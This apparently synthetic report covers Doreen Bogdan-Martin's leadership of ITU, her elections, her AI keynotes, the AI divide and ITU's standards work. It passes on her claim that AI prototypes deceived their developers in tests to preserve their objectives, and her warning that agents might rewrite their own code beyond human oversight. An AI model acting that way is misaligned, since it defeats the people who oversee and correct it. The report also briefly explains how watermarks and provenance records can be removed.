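# Doreen Bogdan-Martin's leadership of ITU and her positions on AI governance

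## Her career, her office and her two elections

Doreen Bogdan-Martin is an American telecommunications official who has headed the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, since January 2023. On 12 November 2026 its member states gave her a second four-year term as Secretary-General. She has used the post to argue that every country should have a say in how the world governs artificial intelligence, that technical standards can help put agreed values into practice in AI systems, and that the UN should organise this work with ITU's help. The United States nominated her both times but opposes much of the role she wants ITU to have in AI. The office lets her do less than its title suggests, which matters when weighing her arguments.

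### ITU and its three sectors

ITU dates from 1865, when governments needed a way to run telegraph traffic across borders. Over the years, its work expanded to cover telephones, radio, television, satellites and the Internet. It became a UN specialised agency in 1947, according to ITU (2022). ITU now has 194 member states and more than 1,000 members from industry and academia.

ITU's work falls into three sectors. The Radiocommunication Sector allocates bands of the radio spectrum and registers satellite orbits, so that one country's transmitters do not interfere with another's. The Telecommunication Standardization Sector agrees on the specifications that let equipment from different makers work together. The Telecommunication Development Sector helps poorer countries build networks and learn to regulate them. The Radio Regulations bind every member state, but ITU's standards, called Recommendations,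 are voluntary unless written into law.

Article 1 of the Constitution of ITU sets out the organisation's purposes, all of which concern telecommunications. They include cooperation between states, technical help for developing countries, and bringing the benefits of new telecommunication technologies to everyone in the world. Bogdan-Martin's efforts to get people online clearly fall within these purposes. AI does not appear in the article, so ITU's work on it rests on decisions member states make at their conferences, chiefly Resolution 214 of 2022.

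### What a Secretary-General can and cannot do

Under ITU's Constitution, the Secretary-General directs the secretariat, coordinates ITU's activities, acts as its legal representative and answers to a council of member states for its finances and administration. She also prepares information for the strategic plan, which gives her quiet influence. Her other work includes convening meetings and speaking publicly. The AI for Good Global Summit, which ITU has organised since 2017 with other UN agencies and Switzerland, gives her a regular opportunity to do both.

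Member states hold the decision-making power in ITU. Their delegations meet every four years at the Plenipotentiary Conference, where each state has one vote. The conference sets general policy and financial limits, adopts the strategic plan, and can amend the ITU Constitution. Between meetings, a 48-member Council governs on the conference's behalf and controls the finances of the secretariat and the sectors.

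She also does not choose her senior colleagues. Other UN agencies have a single elected head, but ITU has five elected officials, according to its voting guide: the Secretary-General, a deputy, and a director for each sector's bureau. The deputy answers to her, but the three directors owe their jobs to the same voters as she does. In *Candidacy for the Post of Secretary-General*, which sets out her plans for a second term, Bogdan-Martin (2025) promised to "champion" the Standardization Bureau's efforts and to "partner" with the Development Bureau. Both verbs describe working with colleagues rather than directing them, which matters because her case on AI relies so heavily on standards.

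The paperwork for the 2026 conference in Doha shows the division of labour. In the list of documents that makes up ITU's *Contributions* (2026), proposals to change Resolution 214 came from Australia and, separately, from China, India and Viet Nam. The papers that the Secretary-General's office filed from mid-October onwards dealt with the timetable, the voting procedure, the conference accounts and the names of candidates. (A year earlier the office had also circulated the notice of Bogdan-Martin's own candidacy, over her own signature.)

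A speech by Bogdan-Martin on AI can bring a subject to ministers' attention, draw companies into the discussion, and give her staff direction within the mandate that member states have already set, but it does not commit any government to anything.

### Three decades in telecommunications policy

She started in 1989 at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the US Department of Commerce that handles telecommunications policy, and represented the United States at ITU meetings on development. In 1993 she went to ITU's Development Bureau on secondment to help prepare its first world development conference, and stayed. For most of the next fifteen years she worked on regulation, advising countries on reforming their telecommunications markets and helping to write ITU's annual report on the subject.

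From 2008 to 2018 she ran the department for strategic planning and membership, which had about 80 staff. She managed relations with member states and the rest of the UN system, and opened ITU's liaison office to the United Nations. Her later conviction that governments, companies and UN agencies need to work together on AI looks much like how that department worked.

Member states elected her Director of the Development Bureau in 2018. The vote was fairly close, with 95 votes for her and 89 needed to win, according to IP-Watch's *UN International Telecommunication Union Re-Elects Leadership* (2018). She was the first woman to win any of ITU's elected leadership posts. From 2019 to 2022, her job was to connect people who were offline. She brokered Giga, a joint project with the UN children's agency UNICEF to connect schools to the internet, and led the secretariat of a partnership on the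 gender gap in technology.

Bogdan-Martin has worked for so long on who gets a connection, and on what terms, that she is likely to see AI first as a question of access. Her second-term plans are consistent with this and include wider access to compute (the chips and data centres that AI needs), which she lists with digital skills as a condition of taking part in AI.

### The 2022 election

Bogdan-Martin stood for Secretary-General at the Plenipotentiary Conference in Bucharest against Rashid Ismailov, a former deputy telecommunications minister of Russia. On 29 September 2022 she won in the first round by 139 votes to 25. The official result from ITU (2022) lists 172 member states present and voting and a required majority of 83. The majority is based on the 164 votes the two candidates received, because ITU does not count blank and invalid ballots, which made up the other eight. CircleID's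 commentary on the day, *ITU Secretary-General Elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2022), wrongly gave Ismailov 15 votes.

Her campaign focused on connectivity and partnerships. She said that ITU "must evolve and sometimes break from old ways" to stay relevant. Biden, her sponsor, made a similar case in *Statement by President Joe Biden on the ITU Secretary-General Candidacy* (2022). He spoke of connecting every school, digital tools for women and girls, and online health services, and asked all UN members to vote for her. Ismailov's platform is harder to determine from the English-language coverage, most of which came from Bogdan-Martin's side. According to a headline in 6GWorld's *Elections completed for ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board*, he backed a "human-centric" Internet, which does not seem to conflict with her goals. CircleID's commentary accused him of a "divisive techno-political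 agenda".

Most observers distinguished the two candidates by the governments behind them. Governments had argued at ITU for years over who should run the Internet. In the multistakeholder model, companies, engineers, civil society and governments set the rules together, as they do at ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the Internet's domain names. In the state-led model, governments set the rules, and a UN body such as ITU would be the natural place to do it. Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, writes that the United States and its allies support the multistakeholder model, while Russia and China support top-down government control. She writes as a participant, having managed the US government's handover of its oversight of ICANN.

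American officials welcomed the result. Alan Davidson, then head of NTIA, called it a victory for everyone who cares about "open, free, interoperable, and secure communications technology", according to Communications Daily's *American Bogdan-Martin Elected as First Woman to Lead ITU*. Michael McCaul, a senior House Republican, called it a win for digital freedom.

Because of the war in Ukraine, it is hard to tell from the margin what member states thought about Internet governance. Reuters' *U.S. candidate beats Russian to head U.N. tech agency* (2022) presents the vote as a test of how many countries still sided with Moscow seven months after the invasion. That reading also needs some care, since member states had earlier blocked an attempt to stop Russian candidates from running, as the AFP report in IBTimes noted. She was also a strong candidate in her own right. Anthony Rutkowski, a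 former counsellor to two Secretaries-General, told Communications Daily that she knew a complicated organisation from some 25 years inside it. Probably all of these factors counted, but their effects can't be separated because the ballot was secret.

Rob Frieden, a telecommunications scholar at Penn State, instead saw the result as a possible mandate for ITU to "stick to its knitting", by which he meant standards, spectrum and development. Roughly speaking, member states now disagree about whether AI belongs in that core work.

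Bogdan-Martin is the first woman to lead ITU. "After 157 years, we shattered the glass ceiling," she said after the vote. She is also the first American in the post since 1965, though some press reports, including *Bogdan-Martin Re-Elected to Lead ITU* (Neenan, 2026), wrongly call her the first American ever to hold it. Gerald Gross of the United States won the office in 1959, when relations between ITU's Western members and Moscow were also bad, and Rutkowski thought his election and hers had a good deal in common.

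### The 2026 election

The United States nominated her again on 10 November 2025, a year ahead of the vote, with a letter from Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Both a Democratic and a Republican administration have thus backed her candidacies. In its covering note, the US mission in Geneva praised her work on connectivity, technical standards, oversight and partnerships with business, but did not mention AI. In her own statement, which the mission forwarded with the note, Bogdan-Martin pledged to lead global dialogues on AI and described AI for Good as the world's leading platform of its kind.

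Bogdan-Martin ran unopposed for her second term, as Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed* reported. She received 164 of the 173 votes cast in Doha, with 83 needed, according to Gulf Times' *ITU Secretary-General reelected for second term* (2026). The other nine delegations seem to have spoiled their ballots or left them blank, the only ways to withhold support in an uncontested secret ballot. Her predecessor, Houlin Zhao of China, also ran unopposed for his second term and received 176 of 178 votes, according to Satellite Markets' *ITU Re-elects Zhao as Director-General* (2018). The difference between the two results is too small to draw conclusions from.

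The size of the vote is also weak evidence of her views on AI, because with only nine votes missing, her supporters must include governments that want ITU to do much more on AI and governments that want it to do much less. At her press conference afterwards, she kept to priorities they share. Gulf Times reported these as reaching the two billion people still offline, pushing "safe and resilient innovation", and continuing to make ITU more agile.

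The new term runs from 1 January 2027 to the end of 2030. It will be her last in this post because ITU limits its officials to two four-year terms in any one elected post, though the rules would let her stand for a different one.

Her colleagues at the top come from four other countries:

| Post | Elected in 2026 | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy Secretary-General | Adel Darwish | Bahrain |
| Director, Radiocommunication Bureau | Eric Fournier | France |
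| Director, Standardization Bureau | Seizo Onoe | Japan |
| Director, Development Bureau | Nele Leosk | Estonia |

The contest for deputy went to a third round, according to The Peninsula's *Bogdan-Martin re-elected ITU chief as deputy’s election heads to third round* (2026). In an upset at the Development Bureau, Leosk unseated the incumbent, Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe. Alexander concludes that democratic nations now control ITU's leadership. That is true of four of the five posts, but the fifth went to Bahrain, a monarchy in which the king holds most of the power. Alexander also points out that no one in the top team is from Africa. The voters chose the team, not Bogdan-Martin, but this is an awkward start to a term for someone who argues that every country should be included.

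### Her management record

Most of what is on record about how she managed ITU in her first term comes from her or from people who wanted her re-elected. The largest figure, which she supplied, is more than $80 billion in commitments from governments and companies through Partner2Connect, a coalition that ITU set up to collect pledges for connectivity. It is unclear from this total how much of the money anyone has spent, or how much they would have spent anyway. On Giga, her campaign statement uses the phrase "connected schools in 40+ countries", while the CV attached to it uses the more careful "advancing school connectivity".

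The internal reforms are specific, so they are easier to check. Bogdan-Martin lists a new oversight unit with an evaluation function, an ombudsman, an ethics charter, and the return of timely external audits, which implies the audits had been running late. The US mission also credited her with better oversight when it nominated her.

Alexander also reports a budget surplus, which she attributes to tighter spending controls and to savings from using AI in translation, without giving a figure for either. For the connectivity pledges, she cites the State Department's statement welcoming the re-election. Her praise for an ITU that is "more transparent, impact-driven, and future-ready" repeats a phrase from Bogdan-Martin's campaign statement word for word, so it adds little as an independent assessment. The translation claim has slightly more support. ITU works in six languages and, on the web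 page listing the Doha documents, invites readers to test a tool called ITU Translate, but this doesn't show how much money the tool saves.

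## Her view of AI's risks and the AI divide

Bogdan-Martin has explained most of her views on the dangers of AI in four annual keynotes at the AI for Good Global Summit, from 2023 to 2026. In all four she worries about the AI divide, the gap between the countries and people able to build, use and help govern AI and those who are not. What she says about the danger of people losing control of AI systems has changed a good deal over those years.

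### Four keynotes

In *AI for Good Global Summit* (July 2023), Bogdan-Martin asked her audience to picture the UN General Assembly on 25 September 2030, fifteen years after governments adopted the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the UN's targets on poverty, health, education and the environment. She described three possible outcomes. In the first, AI had helped cure diseases, raise crop yields and cut the use of fossil fuels, so all 193 countries could declare victory. In the second, AI had gone unchecked, with millions of jobs at risk, disinformation everywhere and social unrest. In the third, the breakthroughs had come but had mostly enriched wealthy countries, because AI had moved faster than efforts to get people online.

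In her view, governance decides which outcome occurs. Governments reach the good outcome by acting early and agreeing on global frameworks. They get unchecked AI if they can't agree on rules, and the unequal world if their rules are not ambitious or inclusive enough. She seems to expect too much from rules here, since a country could have excellent ones and still lack chips, affordable data and trained engineers. When she retold the scenarios to journalists in April 2024, in *AI for Good Virtual Media Roundtable* (2024), she handled this point better by describing the unequal world as one where only a handful of developed countries had enough computing power to lead AI research.

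In 2023, Bogdan-Martin raised loss of control only as questions. She asked whether people would control AI more than it controlled them, and whether it would help humanity or destroy it. She said that many such questions had no answers yet, then moved on to the Sustainable Development Goals.

In May 2024, Bogdan-Martin compared AI to a genie already out of the bottle and made three wishes: that AI rescue the SDGs, that innovation be inclusive, and that AI systems be safe, secure and trustworthy (Bogdan-Martin, 2024, *AI for Good Global Summit 2024*). By safety she mostly meant protection from people who misuse AI. Her examples were deepfakes in an election year, disinformation, damage to young people's mental health and threats to cybersecurity. She said generative AI had brought the world a step closer to human-level AI, but she did not warn about that prospect.

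She was much more direct about her priorities in July 2025. "The biggest risk we face isn't AI eliminating the human race," she said, according to the machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *We are the AI Generation* (2025). She said it was the race to embed AI everywhere without understanding what that would mean for people and the planet. Mishra (2025), in *UN summit confronts AI’s dawn of wonders and warnings*, quoted the line in almost the same words. She was concerned about people who mistake a chatbot's fluent text for meaning, come to depend on it, or let it make consequential decisions for them.

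Moments later she said that AI prototypes had learned to deceive their developers in test environments to preserve their objectives. She called this "a chilling reminder" of the stakes if people build systems they can't fully control. The example is odd just after she played down extinction, because such deception is close to the textbook case of how people might lose control of AI. She didn't name the experiments, so it is hard to know how much weight she puts on them. Perhaps she sees deception as another thing that people rushing to adopt AI have failed to understand.

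By July 2026, loss of control had become prominent in her argument. In *Together for AI for Good*, Bogdan-Martin (2026) said that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, might soon edit their own code and build other agents with little or no human oversight. She also said that "some" warn the next AI system could be the last one people can control.

Her answer was human "agency", which she defined as the power to act, together with judgement and moral responsibility. "Our agency is the power to keep humanity in the loop," she said, in a remark also included in the UN's footage of the day, *ITU / AI for Good Global Summit* (2026). In practice, this meant teaching people AI skills, protecting children, keeping some decisions for humans, and writing standards that give AI agents verifiable identities.

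The speech is less convincing on how people would keep control. She said technology has agency only "if and when we humans decide to give it". That fairly describes a hospital deciding whether to let an AI agent book appointments, but it fits badly with her example from the year before of prototypes that deceived their developers, since presumably nobody decided that they should. She also said that everyone has AI agency, even without access to a frontier model. A teacher who learns to question a chatbot gains some agency, but has no say in how a company trains its next system.

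She also overstated a supporting fact when she said that traffic from AI agents had overtaken human activity on the Internet. ITU's *AI for Good 2026* (2026) claims that automated traffic, which includes search-engine crawlers and simple bots, now makes up more than half of the total.

### Is she right to put loss of control lower?

The case for her 2025 ordering is fairly strong. People already rely on AI systems they don't understand, and billions have little or no access to the technology, so neither problem depends on a forecast. ITU can also help with both by training officials, advising regulators and helping to extend networks, but it has no authority over the companies that build the most advanced models. Careless adoption may also lead to a loss of control, because a misbehaving system can do more damage once people have connected it to banks and hospitals than it could in a laboratory.

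Some of the best material for the opposing case comes from elsewhere in the UN, from the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist, according to the UN's *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) reports that the panel warned in June 2026 that AI could do "catastrophic harm", with or without malicious people behind it. The panel also found that the technology was outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt.

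The panel's warning supports the main premise of people who rank loss of control first, but the warning itself doesn't rank the risks. These people argue that countries can still narrow a divide late, though those who waited will have suffered terribly, whereas people who lose control of a sufficiently capable system may never regain it. Even a small chance of permanently losing control could therefore outweigh a certain but reversible harm. Loss of control would also affect everyone, including people who have never been online.

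Mishra noted in 2025 that some experts expected human-level AI within three years. If they are right, governments can't put off addressing the risk of losing control of AI until they have dealt with the AI divide, which may take decades to close.

The two positions conflict less than the 2025 line suggests. People on both sides want developers to test systems properly, users to understand them, and governments to be able to refuse them. They differ mainly on pace. Someone who fears loss of control most might slow work on the most capable models even if poorer countries had to wait longer for the benefits. Bogdan-Martin has not called for such a slowdown in any of the keynotes. In 2023 she listed a pause on giant AI experiments among the unanswered questions, then said that "AI development will not wait". Wider access to compute, which she favours, could cause a similar conflict, because more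 places that can train powerful models would need supervision. By 2026 she was taking both dangers seriously, but she has not said which she would put first if a government had to choose.

### The numbers behind the divide

Her best-known statistic is that 85% of countries responding to an ITU survey had no AI policy. The survey began with a September 2023 letter, *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Survey* (Bogdan-Martin, 2023), which gave member states about three weeks to reply. Only 69 of the 193 members had answered by the time of ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2024). Of these, 12 were developed countries and 57 were developing, including ten of the least developed. If the 85% covers all 69, ITU found about 59 countries without a policy, roughly three in ten of its members, and had no survey data on the 124 that hadn't replied. Having few rich countries in the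 sample probably raised the share, since many rich countries published AI strategies early.

Bogdan-Martin has usually made clear that the 85% figure covers only the member states that responded. She spoke of "responding Member States" at the governance meeting before the 2024 summit, according to ITU's *AI Governance Day*, and of "respondents" in her 2025 keynote. ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit 2024* (2024) dropped this qualification and gave the figure as 85% of all member states, and Mishra gave it as 85% of countries. Bogdan-Martin seems to have omitted the qualification too in an interview at the 2025 summit, where she said "And 85% don't have an AI strategy" straight after a sentence about countries, according to GZERO Media's *AI for Good depends on global cooperation, says ITU's Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2025).

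The 85% figure was also nearly two years old by then. She sent out a new survey in November 2025 with *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Survey 2025* (Bogdan-Martin, 2025), and ITU was still analysing the replies in March 2026, according to its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). She left the figure out of her 2026 keynote.

Her figure for compute is more solid, but it covers only public cloud computing. In 2025 she said that only 32 countries had compute and more than 150 did not. This comes from research by Zoe Jay Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu at Oxford, which The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* reports with the same numbers. The researchers counted places where public cloud companies host AI chips, so their count would not include machines owned by governments or universities. Countries outside the 32 lack cloud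 compute on their own soil, but scientists there can still rent capacity abroad over the Internet.

Her number, though, overstates how many countries can train AI. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, which gives the total as 33, reports that only 24 of those countries had infrastructure to train models. The other nine could only run models already trained. Brazil was the only country in South America with any such compute, and South Africa the only one in Africa. Of the 132 hubs in the study, 75 were in the United States, China or the European Union. An earlier count with Lehdonvirta as lead author, which TIME covered, found AI chips concentrated in 30 countries, so the evidence of concentration doesn't depend on one method.

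Renting compute from abroad also has drawbacks. Countries with little compute find it harder to do research, build start-ups and keep talented people, according to the NZ Herald, and some officials worry about depending on foreign firms and governments. Lehdonvirta compares compute producers to oil producers.

Bogdan-Martin put the number of people offline at 2.7 billion in 2023, 2.6 billion in 2024 and 2025, and 2.2 billion in 2026. About 0.3 billion of that 0.5 billion fall comes from a revised estimate rather than from people gaining access. When ITU published its estimates for 2025, it also lowered its estimate for 2024 from 2.6 billion to 2.3 billion, as it explains in *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025). The revision accounts for about three-quarters of the drop between her 2025 and 2026 speeches.

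| Keynote | Offline, in her speech | Share of world population | ITU's latest estimate for that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 2.7 billion | about 33% | – |
| May 2024 | 2.6 billion | about 32% | 2.3 billion (29%) |
| July 2025 | 2.6 billion | about 32% | about 2.1 billion (26%) |
| July 2026 | 2.2 billion | about 27% | 2.0 billion (24%) |

The shares in the third column assume a world population of 8.1 to 8.3 billion. In the newest estimates, ITU (2026) put 6.3 billion people online this year and raised its figure for 2025 to 6.1 billion. Her speeches were honest, because she used the current estimate each time. Her phrase "one-third of humanity" was reasonable in May 2024, when ITU's count was still close to that. But because ITU revises its estimates, the trend across her speeches is a poor measure of how fast ITU or anyone else is connecting people.

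The gap between rich and poor countries is better evidence for her argument than the world total. In 2025, 94% of people in high-income countries used the Internet, compared with 23% in low-income countries, according to ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025). Wang (2026), in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*, reports for Xinhua that the 2026 shares are 93% and 32%. A nine-point rise in low-income countries in one year would be extraordinary when the world average rose by two points, and a real fall in high-income countries is unlikely. New data or a change in which countries count as low-income probably explains much of the difference. Even on the newer figures, about two-thirds of people in low-income countries are offline.

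### When the data comes from somewhere else

Bogdan-Martin thinks access to AI would not be enough on its own, because the technology can fail people who have it. In 2025 she described an image-recognition app for smallholder farmers in West Africa. It kept misdiagnosing their livestock because its makers had trained it on pictures of foreign breeds, and the farmers stopped using it.

An app like this compares a new photograph with patterns it learned from its training pictures. If those pictures show only animals with a different coat, build or colouring, the app may mistake a normal feature of a local breed for a symptom, or miss a symptom that looks different on a darker hide. To fix this, the developers would need photographs of local animals, with diagnoses from people who know them, and a trial on local herds before release. More computing power wouldn't help. Bogdan-Martin named neither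 the app nor the country, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence of how often this happens.

Bogdan-Martin offered this as a reason for inclusive governance, which she said is how to make AI reflect local needs. Governance contributes to that goal less directly than she suggests. A rule requiring developers to test a diagnostic tool on local animals would help, but someone would still have to collect the data and pay for it.

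In 2026, Bogdan-Martin gave a hypothetical example about language. If a woman in late pregnancy asks a chatbot in English about swollen legs, it would probably warn her about pre-eclampsia, a complication that Bogdan-Martin said kills more than 70,000 mothers a year. A woman who asks the same question in Kiswahili might get a different answer, or even be told not to worry. The medical knowledge may well be in the model, but developers have far less Kiswahili text than English text to train on, so the model can be worse at understanding the question or at giving the same answer in Kiswahili. Bogdan-Martin didn't cite a test of any particular chatbot.

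The example also shows why her concern for inclusion overlaps with safety. A chatbot that reassures a woman with pre-eclampsia is dangerous, and testers who use only English will miss the problem.

Bogdan-Martin cited Israel Adegoke, a young engineer in Lagos, as an example of what can be done. He built a speech-recognition system that runs offline on cheap hardware, fine-tuned it in Kiswahili, and won a competition run by ITU and Zindi with his model for health questionnaires. In 2025 she had said that AI is more meaningful when it is "locally grown", but Adegoke's work doesn't quite fit that description, because he works in Nigeria and Kiswahili is spoken mainly in East Africa. He succeeded because he trained the model for the right language. The prize isn't evidence that any patient has had better advice as a result.

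### The AI Skills Coalition

Apart from connectivity and standards, her main practical response to the divide is the AI Skills Coalition, a training platform that ITU runs with companies and other organisations. It had more than 50 partners in July 2025. A year later, she said it had 70 partners and offered more than 200 courses in 13 languages.

In March 2026, ITU described a plan to train secondary-school teachers and set up AI clubs in Ghana, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire, working with Google.org and the i.am Angel Foundation, the charity of the musician will.i.am. The clubs are for pupils aged 10 to 18, especially girls and children in rural or underserved areas. By July, Bogdan-Martin was saying that the project was training thousands of students and teachers.

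There is little evidence yet of what the coalition has achieved. Bogdan-Martin gives numbers for partners, courses and languages, which measure only what the coalition offers. ITU's March 2026 report to its Council describes the coalition but does not give the number of people who have taken or finished a course, or describe what they could do afterwards. The report does give participant numbers for other activities, such as the 253 people from 16 member states who took part in a series of workshops in Asia and the Pacific. In 2025 Bogdan-Martin said that young people should learn to tell performance from understanding and fluency from truth. ITU could test learners on these skills before and after a course, which would be a much better measure than the number of courses offered.

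### Should connectivity come first?

One objection is that people without an Internet connection or electricity have more urgent needs than AI. Annalena Baerbock, the President of the UN General Assembly, made a version of this objection at the 2026 summit, arguing that AI is no cure-all and cannot reach the communities that need it most without reliable Internet, telecommunications infrastructure and basic technology (GZERO Media, 2026). ITU agrees with much of this. In *Harnessing AI for humanity*, it calls connecting the people still offline "a prerequisite for using AI".

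The funding shortfall strengthens this objection. ITU estimates that connecting everyone meaningfully by 2030 would cost $2.6 trillion to $2.8 trillion, and pledges to its Partner2Connect coalition total about $80 billion, or roughly 3% of that. Electricity is a bigger gap in her argument. A family that can't charge a phone would get little use from an AI course, but her keynotes mention electricity only as something that AI consumes.

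Still, this doesn't mean AI policy should wait. Wang reports that 97% of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G network, while 24% of people are offline. At least seven in eight of those offline therefore already have a signal where they live. 3G is poorly suited to modern AI, but for most of these people the obstacle to getting online is probably the price of data, the lack of a suitable device, or not knowing how to use one. ITU found in 2025 that mobile broadband was unaffordable in around 60% of low- and middle-income countries. Connecting people includes providing digital training and making data cheaper, and some AI training can be part of the same effort.

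AI can also affect people who are offline, for instance when a bank or ministry uses it to decide who gets a loan or a benefit. Their governments need to be able to question those systems now. Tools like Adegoke's, which run without a connection, can reach some people before they get internet access.

Bogdan-Martin argues that work on connectivity and AI should go together. "Connectivity is an enabler, but it's not evenly distributed," she told GZERO Media in 2025, before calling for investment in local solutions and digital skills. That is sensible as long as AI work doesn't take money from networks. In 2024 industry sponsors still provided most of the funding for AI for Good, which suggests that there was little competition for money then. But by March 2026 the secretariat had asked for additional funding for its AI activities, and the member states that care most about connectivity will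 want to know where it comes from.

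## Why she puts technical standards at the centre

Bogdan-Martin relies on technical standards because she can't order companies to build AI that is safe or fair, and the UN's agreements on AI don't include instructions for engineers.

### Her argument

She starts from the shared principles for digital technology that UN member states adopted in 2024 in the Pact for the Future and the accompanying Global Digital Compact. In her July 2025 keynote, she said countries also needed "shared technical language" to put these principles into practice, according to Digital Watch's transcript. Two days later, in a speech transcribed in Digital Watch's *AI Governance Dialogue* (2025), she compared the UN texts to a compass, which can point a ship in the right direction but can't move it.

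Standards bodies then turn a principle into something people can test. In 2026 Bogdan-Martin said that with a standard you "take a value and build it into the way AI actually operates". For example, a data centre operator can't measure whether it meets the principle that "AI should be sustainable" until a specification defines which energy use to count, and how. Buyers can then use those measurements to compare systems. ITU has a new standard of roughly this kind, for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems.

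People trust systems that pass such tests, and that trust makes a good outcome more likely. In April 2024 Bogdan-Martin called standards a prerequisite for effective guardrails and said that nobody could build trust without them. She also said they "level the playing field" for countries with less technology. A ministry with no AI engineers can cite a published specification in a tender instead of writing its own, and choose between suppliers whose products work together. A small local company can build to the same specification as a multinational.

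The strongest part of her case for standards is that they turn principles into specifications. Building trust is harder, because it requires someone independent to run the tests and publish the results. Common standards do help level the field for countries that buy AI, but they don't give anyone compute. She also said that people should not see standards as constraints on innovation. That is too simple, because a safety standard is useful only if it sometimes stops people from doing something.

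### How ITU makes a standard

ITU's Standardization Sector does this work in study groups, where government officials sit with engineers from companies and academics. Each group has a list of "Questions", or defined subjects, such as the security of AI. Members propose a new piece of work under a Question, editors draft it, and the group revises the draft until it reaches consensus.

Approval then follows one of two routes. For most technical texts, the group gives its "consent" and members have a few weeks to comment before the text becomes a Recommendation. If a text touches on policy or regulation, the group "determines" that it is ready, and ITU consults member states before the group approves it at a later meeting. ITU also sets up focus groups, which are open to non-members and do preparatory work. They can't approve a Recommendation, so they pass their results to a study group.

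AI standards are voluntary, but ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025) lists several reasons to follow them, including easier compliance with the law and access to markets. Governments can also make a standard binding by writing it into law or requiring it of companies that want public contracts. World Trade Organization rules add some pressure, because members are supposed to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist and would work.

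A standard can also spread because everyone else uses it. ITU first published X.509, its format for digital certificates, in 1988, and web browsers now use certificates in that format to check that they have reached the right site.

### What the AI standards cover

In July 2025 Bogdan-Martin said that ITU had published over 150 AI-related standards and was developing more than 100 others. By March 2026 ITU was reporting a total of over 470. That figure covers standards and "related publications", both finished and in draft, so the increase doesn't measure growth in standards alone.

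Most of this work concerns AI inside telecommunications. ITU's study groups write specifications for managing 5G networks with machine learning, predicting the quality of a phone call, balancing network loads and compressing images. These specifications are useful and typical of ITU, but few of them build a contested value into an AI system, so the total is weak support for her larger argument. The newer work on deepfakes and AI agents is much more relevant to that argument.

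ITU develops standards alongside the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its partners in the World Standards Cooperation. In May 2024 the three promised a unified framework for AI standards. Their most practical joint product so far is a searchable database, launched in July 2025, which listed over 800 standards and technical publications by March 2026 and also covers work by the engineers' association IEEE. The database provides links to the texts but does not contain them. ITU's Recommendations are generally free to download, but ISO and IEC sell most of their standards, and their prices are an obstacle for the small companies and poorer countries that Bogdan-Martin wants standards to help.

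The three bodies also hold an annual summit. At the second, in Seoul in December 2025, they issued a joint statement on AI standards. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) put expected attendance at more than 300 people from 65 countries.

### Marking what is real and what is generated

In her May 2024 keynote, Bogdan-Martin said that ITU had convened leading experts on watermarking and content verification "to establish robust and reliable standards". The experts met the next day, 31 May, and decided to set up a standing group, according to ITU's *AI and Multimedia authenticity standards collaboration*. ITU, ISO and IEC manage the group with three other bodies: the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the Internet's core standards; the image-coding group JPEG; and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity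 (C2PA), an industry body. Other participants include a Chinese government research academy and the human rights group Witness, according to the World Standards Cooperation.

The group maps existing standards and looks for gaps, which is a more modest job than the keynote implied. In July 2025 it published a policy paper and a technical paper. ITU's *Technical paper on AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards* sorts existing specifications into five clusters: content provenance, trust and authenticity, asset identifiers, rights declarations and watermarking. It isn't a new standard, but it helps a regulator who doesn't know which of a dozen specifications to ask for.

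With C2PA's provenance method, which differs from watermarking, a camera or editing program attaches a record of a file's origin and edits. It computes a digital fingerprint of the content and signs the record with a secret key. If anyone alters the content afterwards, the fingerprint no longer matches. A valid signature therefore shows who vouched for the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the scene was genuine, because a person can point a signing camera at a staged event or at a screen. Anyone can also remove the record by taking a screenshot.

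A watermark is a faint pattern that an AI generator adds to the pixels or sound, which a matching detector can find. It often survives cropping and compression, but a determined person can sometimes remove it, or copy it onto a real photograph to make the photograph look fake. People who run a model on their own computers may be able to switch the watermark off. Finding a watermark is fairly good evidence that a particular generator made the image, but failing to find one is very little evidence that the image is real.

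Both techniques help honest publishers, such as broadcasters, prove that a clip is their own. They do less to stop forgery, because someone who fakes a candidate's voice has no reason to label the fake. Bogdan-Martin was worried about this kind of misuse in 2024. Participants in a 2025 ITU roundtable accepted that standards can supply definitions and frameworks but can't deal with the sources of misinformation.

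The group's more recent work takes account of these limits. In *From deepfakes to digital trust*, Sala describes AMITO, a checking tool built by young researchers in the group she chairs. People forward a suspicious image to it on WhatsApp or Telegram, and it checks provenance, metadata and signs of manipulation. It then gives a verdict and explains the evidence and the uncertainty. This is a better design than a bare "real" or "fake", though Sala gives no figures for how often AMITO is right.

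### Identity for AI agents

By 2026 Bogdan-Martin had turned to AI agents. In her keynote she asked, "Who are they?", pointing out that the agents buying and selling in hospitals and banks have no "phone numbers, passports or ID numbers".

The difficulty is easiest to see when one agent passes a task to another. *Approaches to Agentic AI Identity Management* (Fayad, 2026), a presentation at an ITU workshop, describes a user who instructs an assistant agent, which instructs a procurement agent, which deals with a supplier's agent. Before shipping, the supplier needs to know which organisation runs the procurement agent, who authorised the order, how much the agent may spend, and whether anyone has since withdrawn that authority. Existing identity systems were designed for people, devices and organisations, not for chains like this, and Fayad found no standard that covered the whole problem.

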